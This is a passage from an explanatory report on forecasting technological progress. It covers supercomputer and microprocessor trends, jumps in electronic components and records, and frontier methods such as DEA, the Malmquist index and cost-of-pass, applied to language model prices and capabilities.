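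March 2021 falls near the start of the forecast window. The Chinese machines fit the rest of the forecast less well, since neither Cray nor IBM built them. According to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, one of them used an older manufacturing process, while the United States was counting on better energy efficiency. When exaflop machines arrived therefore depended partly on how much power each buyer would accept.

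The comparison also depends on what exascale means. DARPA's study also set targets for memory and storage to grow by about a thousand times, without considering cost. The *Frontier* paper says that technology costs did not fall by a factor of 1,000, which limited the growth of many of these resources. LINPACK speed is easy to forecast and check, but a scientist whose program needs a lot of memory would have seen less progress than it suggests.

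### Microprocessors after 2004

Anderson and colleagues published their multi-attribute study of Moore's law in 2002, two years before processors stopped getting faster in the way they had for decades.

Until then, manufacturers had made transistors smaller, lowered the voltage and raised the clock rate, which is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Around 2004 they could no longer reduce the voltage fast enough, so higher clock rates would have produced more heat than anyone could remove economically. Manufacturers instead put several processor cores on each chip. Kogge and Resnick measured the effect on the ten fastest supercomputers:

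| Measure | Yearly factor before 2004 | Yearly factor after 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| LINPACK speed | About 1.8 | About 1.8 |
| Clock rate | Well above 1, with periods above 1.5 | About 1 |
| Cores per processor chip | 1 | About 1.3 |
| Memory per core | Above 1.5 from 2000 | 1 or less |

A trend line through LINPACK speed would have shown no break until at least 2013, but one through clock rate would have failed badly. Even at 20% growth a year, clock rates would have risen from 3 gigahertz in 2004 to 18 gigahertz by 2014, whereas Frontier's main processors, from 2022, run at 2 gigahertz.

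A frontier model that includes clock rate and uses a single rate of change for all outputs would miss the break, because it would forecast that clock rate keeps rising along with everything else. A model from 2002 would also have had no reason to include the number of cores, since every chip had one. Transistor count, which the 2002 study considered too narrow, was steadier. JASON noted in 2013 that it was still growing in line with Moore's law, though the extra transistors now went into more cores and no longer made each core much faster. Adding attributes to a model describes a product more fully but also adds ways for the forecast to be wrong.

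Durairajan, Prado and colleagues updated the model with multicore chips in *Forecasting Microprocessor Technology in the Multicore Era Using TFDEA* (2013). They combined a Stanford University database with benchmark results from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation and specifications from manufacturers such as Intel and AMD. They thought the new rate of change was better for forecasting because it included the latest chips. That is a sensible reason to prefer it, but only later products can show whether it forecasts better. The update also came nine years after the break, by which time a forecaster using the old rate could already have made large errors.

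The cost of transistors changed more gradually. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), the economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that making transistors smaller had reduced the manufacturing cost of each one by an average of 20% to 30% a year while the old pattern lasted, and presented evidence that the decline had since slowed. A slowdown like this is harder to detect than the end of rising clock rates because prices also depend on competition and on the quality of each new chip. Several years can pass before it stands out from ordinary variation.

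### Forecasting the growth of the whole list

Forecasters can overestimate growth even when they know it has slowed. In November 2019 the forecasting site Metaculus asked how fast the combined speed of all 500 machines on the TOP500 list would grow per year, on average, over the three years ending in November 2023 (*What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate of the sum*, 2019). The median answer of its 26 forecasters was 51.4%, and actual growth was 38%.

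The result, 38% growth a year, was only just inside the middle half of the community's distribution, which ran from 37.1% to 66.6%. Growth at the median forecast of 51.4% would have multiplied speed by about 3.5 over three years, compared with 2.6 at 38%, so the median implied a final speed about a third too high. The question stayed open until January 2023, when the lists for two of the three years were already out, so forecasters could have corrected their estimates.

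This is one question with few forecasters, and a result near the edge of the middle half is not unusual. The question is also about the combined performance of 500 machines rather than the exascale date. That total depends on how many old machines their owners replace and on whether countries submit their fastest systems. A frontier method would suit it poorly because most of the machines are not state of the art.

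### AI chips and AI supercomputers

The speed of AI supercomputers is growing much faster than that of the machines on the TOP500 list, but much of this growth comes from using more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The speed of the leading systems doubled every nine months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, while hardware cost and power needs roughly doubled each year.

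Speed per watt and speed per dollar therefore grew by only about 26% a year. If past growth rates continue, a company that wants an AI supercomputer ten times as fast as today's best would have to wait about two and a half years, or about ten years if it also wants to keep power draw and cost at today's level.

The first date assumes that companies will keep doubling their spending and electricity supply every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, already needed about 300 megawatts, 14 times as much as Frontier, and cost about $7 billion. Scientific supercomputers improved more slowly as they approached the limit of what their buyers would pay for power. Private companies have accepted a far higher limit, but a forecaster still has to estimate it.

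A frontier forecast of AI supercomputers should therefore use total cost and power as inputs and speed as an output. For individual chips, the inputs would be price and power. The outputs would also need to include memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory) and the speed of the links between chips, because a chip that has to wait for data can't use all its arithmetic units. For example, each half of the GPU package in the Frontier supercomputer has twice the 64-bit speed of the previous model but the same number of memory stacks.

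Forecasters also have to compare speeds at the same numerical precision. LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, while AI calculations often use 16 bits or fewer, which lets the same chip do more operations a second. In its June 2022 announcement, TOP500 gives Fugaku a theoretical peak above one exaflop but lists 537 petaflops in the table, because the higher figure is for lower precision. If a manufacturer adds a 4-bit format, a model that mixes precisions could wrongly show a huge advance of the frontier. Treating each precision as a separate output would avoid this, but older chips would have zeros for the newer formats.

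Tudorie's rule requires at least three products per attribute, so a model with two inputs and four outputs needs at least 18 chips, and more if the forecaster wants separate rates for different types of chip. Few companies make leading AI chips, and large buyers often negotiate prices in private. A smaller model with only speed, memory bandwidth, power and price would need at least 12 chips, but it would miss any design whose main advantage is in the links between chips.

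## How frontiers move: steady growth or jumps

A frontier can average 15% growth a year by improving about 15% every year, or by standing still for four years and doubling in the fifth. A forecast that uses a single rate of change assumes the steady pattern. The long-run level is the same either way, but the date of the next better product is much harder to predict if progress comes in jumps.

### Electronic components

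M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, combined 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. They tracked individual specifications, which they call capabilities, such as the clock frequency of memory chips. For each capability, they took the 99th percentile of each year's products, or the 1st percentile where lower is better. They defined the frontier as the best of these yearly values so far. A percentile is affected less by one misreported specification than the single best value would be.

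M'Hamdi and Jeong define an advance as a gain of more than about 26% between one usable year and the next, and they group advances in consecutive years into an episode. Across 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted only one year. That share stayed between 72% and 83% when they set the threshold for an advance anywhere from 12% to a doubling. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied on average 79.3% of the improvement, measured in logarithms. Memory clocks improved more gradually, though, and the output current of one type of voltage regulator hardly changed.

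These figures need a benchmark. A running maximum can only rise or stay level, so it always looks like a staircase. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge this but did not test their results against a model of smooth progress or of rare random events. As a rough comparison, steady growth would produce a third of the three-year gain in the first year. Steady growth faster than 26% a year would count as one long episode, and slower growth would never count as an advance.

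Random jumps fit the data much better. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, about 11% of the yearly observations were advances. If every year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year. If the jumps were also equal in size and nothing happened in between, the first year would supply 89% of the three-year gain. The actual figures are somewhat lower, perhaps because advances cluster a little, because smaller gains occur in some of the years between them, or because the 29 capabilities advance more often than the larger set. Gaps in the data can also make several years of gradual progress look like one jump.

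The average product can fall far behind the frontier. In the typical capability, only 1.46% of products came within 25% of it. When M'Hamdi and Jeong compared the median product with a 95th-percentile frontier, the gap widened in 179 of the 204 capabilities, typically by a factor of 2.4 over the whole record. Part of the widening comes from the definitions, which allow the median to fall but not the frontier. Still, a trend line through typical products would usually have underestimated the best ones.

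### Predicting the next advance

M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether data on the wider market help predict the next advance. Their basic model estimated the chance that a capability would advance in a given year from four measures of its own history: how much the frontier had recently moved, how much the yearly 99th percentile had recently moved, how long ago the last advance was, and how high the frontier stood. A larger model added twenty indicators, including the number of manufacturers near the top, the growth in the number of products, the progress of the second-placed manufacturer and recent advances in related specifications.

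For each of the 19 test years from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both models to earlier years and scored their predictions for that year. The score was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen capability that advanced a higher chance of advancing than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

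The twenty extra indicators lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074) and made the ranking worse in 15 of the 19 years. The largest drop was in 2009, from 0.539 to 0.283, but only four capabilities advanced that year, so each one determined a quarter of the score. Without 2009 and 2016, the other very bad year, the average drop is 0.024. Gradient boosting, a more flexible type of model, gave much the same result.

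The market may still contain useful signals that these models could not extract. The earliest fits had as few as 55 observations for up to 24 variables, and many values were missing. The catalogues also lack price and sales data, which might show where buyers would pay for something better.

Frontier history also predicted advances poorly. The basic model's probabilities were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.436, where 1 is ideal. If it gave one capability four times the odds of another, the real odds were only about 1.8 times as high. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.0980. That is slightly worse than the 0.0975 from forecasting an 11% chance for every capability in every year, although nobody could have known the exact 11% in advance. The larger model scored worse still, at 0.1048. When it gave chances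 of between 30% and 40%, advances followed only 10% of the time.

The time since the last advance didn't help much in predicting the next one. The chance of an advance seemed to fall slightly as the wait grew, but the pattern disappeared when M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall rate. Several years without an advance therefore gave planners no reason to consider a capability "due" for one.

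### Steps and records in other technologies

Other studies have found similar patterns outside electronics. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets in 2005 and found that performance improved in steps separated by periods of little improvement, rather than along the single S-curve that many forecasters fit. Sood and Tellis later helped to turn this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies. It reports that Step And Wait predicted better than traditional methods, and that Moore's law did not hold for every technology even within a single market. The model's developers ran this comparison themselves, as TFDEA's developers did in most of its tests.

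Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied how often people break records. Their data cover 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, programming contests, Formula 1 and AI (385 tasks). They counted the attempts between one record and the next, and found that a few very long waits contained most of the attempts. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take, and another record was more likely soon after recent ones.

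They explain this with a model in which people either start over or refine the best existing solution one component at a time. A successful refinement moves the search to a new component, where further gains are easier, so records come in bursts. In the model, if a task has gone 40 attempts without a record, there is about an even chance that the next record will take more than 40 further attempts, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 360.

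Such bursts also make the long run harder to predict. If records were independent and a forecaster expected 100 of them, the actual number would typically be off by at most 10. In Yin and Wang's data, the typical error grew roughly in proportion to the expected number, so the percentage error did not shrink over time. Two tasks in the same field could have very different totals because one had an early burst.

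These results don't translate directly into forecast dates. If researchers make more attempts each year, records can keep arriving at a steady pace even though each takes more attempts than the last. Yin and Wang also count every improvement as one record, whatever its size, but a forecaster of performance needs to know how large the improvements are.

The research group AI Impacts looked for much larger jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). The group measured a jump by how many years earlier the new level arrived than the previous trend predicted. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had one of over a century that clearly departed from the trend. Those very large jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend. The researchers chose trends that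 seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound.

The size of a jump depends on the trend assumed before it. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. On a hyperbolic curve, which fits the accelerating growth of earlier warships better, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

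Some jumps also came from measuring a single attribute. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they didn't count towards the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. A frontier model with both speed and range as outputs would have included them much earlier, so a forecaster could have watched their range approach that threshold. Using several attributes has this advantage only if the forecaster knows which ones matter.

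### What jumps do to a forecast date

Suppose a frontier improves only by doubling, and the doublings come at random, once every five years on average. In the long run, it grows by a factor of about 1.15 a year, or 15%. The table shows how long it would take for a product to beat today's frontier by a given factor, first if growth were a steady 15% a year and then with the random doublings.

| Target compared with today's frontier | Steady forecast | Doublings needed | Average wait | Range with an 80% chance |
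|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.7 years | 1 | 5 years | 0.5 to 11.5 years |
| 2 times | 5 years | 1 | 5 years | 0.5 to 11.5 years |
| 4 times | 10 years | 2 | 10 years | 2.7 to 19.4 years |
| 32 times | 25 years | 5 | 25 years | 12.2 to 40.0 years |

The average rate correctly predicts the average wait for the three larger targets, though actual waits vary very widely. For the smallest target, the predicted wait is far too short. At a steady rate, a product 10% better than today's best should arrive in about eight months, but it actually has to wait for the next doubling, as does a product twice as good. Single-rate forecasts are therefore least reliable for small improvements, which are often what a buyer is waiting for.

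For more distant targets, the range of likely dates is narrower relative to the wait because early and late jumps partly cancel out. This assumes the jumps are independent, and much less would cancel out if they came in bursts like those Yin and Wang found. A random walk with drift treats the doublings as large shocks, so its error bars are more realistic over decades than over a year or two, when the most likely outcome is no change.

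The measured rate also depends on when the forecaster measures it. In this example, a ten-year period contains two doublings on average. A forecaster who starts work because a breakthrough has just happened will count that doubling plus an average of two earlier ones. Three doublings in ten years give an annual growth factor of 1.23, which puts a fourfold improvement 6.7 years away when the true average is 10. If the forecaster instead measures after five years without progress, the ten-year window contains only one doubling on average, so the growth factor falls to 1.07 and the forecast lengthens to 20 years. TFDEA is especially sensitive to a recent jump because it gives the latest growth the most weight.

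Some recent jumps may mark the start of faster growth, and discounting those would be a mistake. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. But Grace counted 88 jumps of ten years or more, so many may have had no lasting effect on growth. Among electronic components, only about a fifth of the three-year gain came in the two years after an advance. A forecaster who has just seen a jump could reasonably make one forecast at the old rate and another at a faster one, and wait for more data before choosing between them.

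The same problem affects attempts to detect faster AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes fitting a trend line to each company's benchmark scores, then comparing its latest leading model with the one before. One proposed threshold is progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 12 points a year, and its new model scores 15 points higher than one released three months earlier. That would meet the threshold whether it was part of a lasting acceleration or a single jump after a slow year. The scores of the next few models would help distinguish the two.

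### How far components can stand for AI systems

Electronic components and AI models are both commercial products, and the frontier for each depends on a small number of the best ones. The record for components is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI frontier moves evenly, but it is a much weaker guide to how often AI will jump or by how much.

One difference is that a megahertz means the same thing in 2005 and 2023, whereas *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that new versions of AI benchmarks did not always keep the old scale and that evaluation methods changed. A revised test can therefore create an apparent jump or hide a real one. Benchmarks also stop showing progress once scores approach the maximum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measures the months between frontier advances by eight leading AI developers on 24 benchmarks, and ends the record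 for three older ones, MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, at their last advance. It also leaves out any developer with fewer than two advances on a benchmark, since there is no gap to measure. This exclusion is sensible, but it removes some of the longest waits and could make progress look more regular than it was.

Individual AI capabilities may also be jumpier than AI systems as a whole because each one is a single feature. In the AI Impacts survey, individual features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. An index that combines many AI benchmarks should be smoother than any one of them if their jumps come at different times. Leading AI developers also release several models a year, so yearly data could make several small steps look like one large jump.

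Direct evidence on AI is limited. Neither of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. But ten years is a very high threshold in a fast-moving field. Ten years of progress is a 22% improvement at 2% a year and a 150-fold improvement at 65% a year. A jump of two or three years would fall below the threshold but still matter a great deal to an AI forecaster. The image-recognition trend also covered only two years before AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

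The 385 AI tasks that Yin and Wang studied showed the same long waits and bursts as the other fields, although the average task had only about 27 attempts (10,439 algorithms in total). Their model also predicts that progress depends on who can see the best solution. In programming contests, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading entries as when the entries were hidden. If AI works the same way, developers that keep their best models closed can continue refining them, while their competitors depend more on rare leaps.

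Forecasters also cannot tell from past jumps in AI whether the next one will bring a lasting change in the growth rate. The introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seems to have brought one.

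## Frontier methods applied to language models

Language models differ in price, speed and quality, and several research groups have built frontiers for them. Most only describe past progress, but one group, which studied training compute, also checked its frontier against models released later.

Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues (2022) applied data envelopment analysis (DEA) to 14 language models in *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis*, and knew of no earlier work that had done so. They treated each model as a unit that turns resources, such as training time and parameters, into benchmark scores. They called the choice of inputs and outputs "necessarily subjective", and warned that constant returns can be a poor assumption because extra training time usually brings diminishing returns. In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti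 and colleagues (2025) used a variant of DEA to compare the benchmark performance of 30 models with their energy, water and carbon footprints, and ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the most eco-efficient. Both studies compare models at a single point in time, so neither gives a rate of change.

### The Malmquist index

The Malmquist index measures how much a company's productivity changed between two dates. It has two parts. Technical change is the movement of the frontier, and efficiency change is how far the company caught up with the frontier or fell behind it.

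Suppose an AI company offers 20 benchmark points per dollar in year 1 and 60 in year 2, while the best offer on the market goes from 40 to 80. The company's efficiency is its own figure divided by the frontier's. The table shows it for both offers against both frontiers:

| | Year 1 frontier (40) | Year 2 frontier (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 offer (20) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Year 2 offer (60) | 1.50 | 0.75 |

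The company's efficiency rose from 0.50 to 0.75, so efficiency change is 1.5. Each offer's efficiency is half as high against the year 2 frontier as against the year 1 frontier, so technical change is 2. Multiplying the two changes gives a Malmquist index of 3, which matches the company's improvement from 20 to 60.

With several attributes, the two rows can give different answers, because the frontier may have moved further near one offer than near the other. The standard formulas, as Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano (2022), in *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR*, set them out, therefore take a geometric mean:

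technical change = √[(D₁(new) / D₂(new)) × (D₁(old) / D₂(old))]

efficiency change = D₂(new) / D₁(old)

Here D₁(new) is the efficiency of the year 2 offer against the year 1 frontier, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Someone forecasting the best product needs only technical change, which plays the same role as TFDEA's rate of change.

The analyst also has to decide which products form each frontier. A contemporary frontier contains only the products of its period, so it can move backwards if a company withdraws the best one. A sequential frontier also contains all earlier products, so it can never move backwards.

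### A frontier of price and quality

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) applied DEA and the Malmquist index to the prices of language models. Developers charge by the token, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. Du collected the prices of 318 models on 28 March 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers. Du used a blended price per token as the input and a quality score from 0 to 100, based on benchmark results, as the output.

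Under constant returns, only two models were on the frontier. Both came from the developer Liquid and cost $0.01 per million tokens. The average efficiency was 0.087, so a typical model cost 11.5 times the frontier price for its quality.

Du also calculated Malmquist indices for three successive periods:

| Period | Technical change | Efficiency change | Malmquist index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 2.91 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
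| First to fourth quarter of 2024 | 4.13 | 0.99 | 4.11 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The middle period lasted only nine months, so its factor of 4.13 is equivalent to 6.6 a year. A forecaster who carried this rate forward at the end of 2024 would have expected the same quality to cost less than a sixth as much a year later, but by Du's measure the frontier did not move. Averaging over both earlier periods would not have helped much, since the combined rate was still 4.1 a year.

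TFDEA with effective dates would still have given the old, fast rate at the end of 2025, because it leaves out periods without new records.

The halt may have more to do with how Du built the frontier than with AI progress. With one input, one output and constant returns, the frontier is a single number, the best ratio of quality to price. Prices for input tokens ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million, while quality scores ranged only from 35 to 95, so price almost entirely determines which models are efficient. A model with the top score of 95 could join Liquid's models on the frontier only if it cost $0.027 or less per million tokens. Du found that changing the quality scores by 20% left the ranking of models the same and took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that quality hardly affects the ranking.

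Constant returns also don't make sense for a score with a maximum. If $0.01 buys 35 points, then $0.03 should buy 105 points on a 100-point scale. Under variable returns, the model with the highest score is always on the frontier, because no mix of other models can match it. Du's ranking under variable returns had a correlation of 0.77 with the ranking under constant returns. The frontier that did not move in 2025 therefore consisted mainly of very cheap models.

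The data behind the indices are also thin. The 318 prices all come from one day, so the earlier frontiers must use other data, presumably the 62 prices of notable models since 2020 that Du compiled by hand. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. The three technical changes multiply to a 12-fold improvement from early 2023 to late 2025, but Du reports that the cost of equivalent quality fell by 99.3% over this period, which would be about a 143-fold improvement.

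Du dates a structural break in prices to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market at much lower prices. The reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence because Du tested every possible date and chose the one with the strongest result. Even if the break was real, extrapolating the new pace would have made the forecast for 2025 worse.

### Prices at a fixed level of performance

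*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the price of a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It used the cost of running the whole benchmark, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model needs. The number of tokens matters because reasoning models can have a low price per token but use many more tokens.

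They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and fitted this equation:

ln(price) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + b₂ × year

The coefficient b₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on competition mathematics, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The rate for software engineering was similar but was estimated from only 21 data points. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that weren't on the frontier, the estimated rates were smaller by almost a factor of two. Fitting a line to all models would have underestimated how quickly prices at the frontier were falling.

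How fast prices fell also depended heavily on performance. In the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest range. This probably explains much of the difference from Du's result, since Du's frontier depends on the cheapest models. Extrapolating a factor of 4.1 a year would have overestimated the fall in prices for weak models and greatly underestimated it for strong ones. Lim and Anderson's segmented rates would suit this pattern if each range contains enough models.

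While the price of achieving a given score fell, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as they became larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that performance on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast at a fixed cost as it did overall. A trend line through record scores would therefore overestimate progress for someone with a fixed budget. A frontier method that includes cost as an input separates progress at a fixed cost from progress that comes from spending more, which is one of the best reasons to use such a method for AI.

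These results cover a 19-month period. Gundlach and colleagues did not fit the equation to the earlier months and test it on the later ones, so their study does not show how well the rates would have worked as forecasts.

### The cost of a correct answer

A cheap model isn't a bargain if it usually gets the answer wrong. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined price and accuracy in one measure:

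cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt is correct

A model's cost-of-pass on a problem is the average cost of getting a correct answer. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost-of-pass is 40 cents. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can recognize a correct answer. The frontier cost-of-pass for a problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and a human expert. Erol and colleagues averaged the frontier cost-of-pass over the problems in a benchmark, and recalculated it as developers released ten models between May 2024 and February 2025.

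The pattern depended on the type of task. For basic arithmetic and questions that mainly require knowledge, the cost typically dropped sharply with the first few models and then levelled off. For harder mathematics, it fell more steadily. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

cost = a·e^(−bt) + c

where t is time in months and c is a floor. The part above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Over a full year, these would be factors of 24.5 and 3.2.

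The floor makes a big difference to a forecast. If it is 20% of the starting cost, a year at the MATH-500 rate would cut the cost to 23% of that starting cost, a 4.3-fold fall instead of a 24.5-fold one. The floor is also hard to estimate, because the curve has three parameters and the study covers only ten models.

Including a human expert also affects the trend. Suppose an expert charges $15 per problem, and models solve 80% of the problems for about a cent each. The average cost is then about $3 per problem, almost all of it paid to the expert for the problems that models can't solve. Making the models ten times cheaper would barely change the average, but if models could solve half of the remaining problems, it would nearly halve. The frontier cost-of-pass can therefore reflect progress in ability more than falling prices.

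Erol and colleagues also removed each type of model in turn and recalculated the final frontier. Without reasoning models, the cost on AIME 2024 would have been about five times higher. On two-digit addition, removing reasoning models made no difference, but removing the small, cheap models would have raised the cost about 15-fold. Much of the measured progress in harder mathematics thus came from a new type of model. A forecaster who fitted a curve just before reasoning models appeared would have missed that progress, and one who did so just afterwards might have expected such gains to continue.

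The table shows how long a tenfold fall in cost would take at the rates from all three studies:

| Study | Measure | Period | Factor per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Best ratio of quality to price | Early 2023 to early 2024 | 2.9 | 2.2 years |
| Du | Best ratio of quality to price | Early to late 2024 | 6.6 | 1.2 years |
| Du | Best ratio of quality to price | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.0 | Never |
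| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a score in the highest GPQA-Diamond range | April 2024 to November 2025 | 31 | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a score in the lowest GPQA-Diamond range | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.7 | 4.3 years |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost of a correct answer on MATH-500, above the floor | May 2024 to February 2025 | 24.5 | 9 months |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost of a correct answer on AIME 2024, above the floor | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2 | 2.0 years |

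A forecaster can get almost any answer from these rates, so it is essential to choose a task and performance level close to what the user needs.

### Capability boundaries

A developer planning a training run needs to know what score a model can reach with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Most are variants of a smaller number of base models, which other developers have trained further, for example to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared each variant's score with the compute used to train its base model.

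Their capability boundary is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. They assume that it follows an S-shaped curve:

boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ compute)))

Here y₀ is the lowest possible value, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and b cannot be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary.

To put the curve near the top of the data instead of through the middle, Zhang and colleagues use pinball loss, which penalizes errors differently depending on their direction. If r is a model's score minus the boundary, then

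loss = 0.98 × r if the model is above the boundary

loss = 0.02 × (−r) if it is below

A model 10 points above the boundary adds 9.8 to the total loss, while one 10 points below adds only 0.2. Raising the boundary by one point therefore lowers the loss by 0.98 for each model above it and raises the loss by 0.02 for each model below it. The total decrease equals the total increase when 2% of models are above the boundary, so minimizing the loss puts the boundary at the 98th percentile. The actual fit uses a slightly smoothed version of this loss, because the sharp corner at r = 0 makes fitting harder.

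### Why use a percentile instead of the maximum?

The best score tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if nobody gets better at training models. Suppose the scores at a given level of compute follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 models will score about 65 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 82. The 98th percentile of the distribution is 71 in both cases. A frontier based on the maximum would show progress simply because more people had trained models.

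A single misleading result can also distort the maximum. One variant of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, had "Benchmaxx" in its name and scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next-best variant scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that such isolated results can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked answers. Real improvements usually show up in several variants. TFDEA would use the 48% score to set the frontier and rate the other variants as far behind it.

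A percentile can also exclude a real breakthrough. Only a few models are at the leading edge of AI at any time, and someone forecasting the next record is interested in exactly the models in the top 2%. The capability boundary is therefore a better guide to what a competent developer can expect than to what the best developer will achieve.

### Testing the boundary on later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next one. Their main measure was coverage error, the share of later models at or below the boundary minus the intended 98%.

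Four of the six benchmarks mostly test knowledge and general reasoning, and on these the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points. The error was larger on the hard mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions, because too many later models exceeded the boundary. The mathematics boundary also kept rising. Further training improves a base model most on these two benchmarks, so better training methods had more room to raise scores without any increase in the base model's compute.

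Coverage error barely penalizes a boundary for being too high. An error of −2 points means that 4% of later models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended. But the error cannot exceed +2 points, even for a useless boundary of 100% that no model could beat. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked the pinball loss, which penalizes boundaries that are too high, and found it stable on the same four benchmarks.

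Including compute improved the boundary modestly. Measured separately at different levels of compute, its average coverage error on later models was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. Its pinball loss was about a fifth lower.

They then evaluated another 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, that were missing from the leaderboard. The best scores on most tasks still fell within the old boundaries. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the boundary rose mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

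The tests between periods are much better evidence than a good fit to past data, but they don't test forecasts of the leading edge of AI. They looked only about one quarter ahead and covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they don't show whether the curve works for a model larger than any before it. Like a scaling law, the boundary also can't be used to predict dates without a separate forecast of compute.

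The stability depends on using compute as the input. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Yet MMLU-Pro was one of the four benchmarks with a stable boundary for compute. Both results can be true if developers trained the newer small models on more data, which takes more compute. A forecaster who used model size instead of compute as the input would have seen the frontier move much faster.

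### How well AI fits the assumptions of DEA

No published study appears to use TFDEA to forecast the release dates of AI models. *Efficiency Assessment of the Artificial Intelligence Market* applies DEA to AI from 2016 to 2024, but it compares the size of the hardware market with the size of the AI product market and does not forecast when models will be released. It is therefore unclear whether TFDEA would beat a trend line for language models, though the available data give some idea of where it would work well.

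In some ways, language models suit DEA better than the technologies researchers have tried it on. The fighter-jet test had only 12 older aircraft, while Gundlach and colleagues had prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond alone. Users also face trade-offs between price, speed and accuracy.

DEA assumes that averages of existing products are possible. This is unusually realistic for language models, which are easier to average than products such as display panels. Suppose model A answers 50% of questions correctly at 1 cent each, and model B answers 90% correctly at 9 cents each. A user who sends a random half of the questions to each model will average 70% correct at 5 cents per question.

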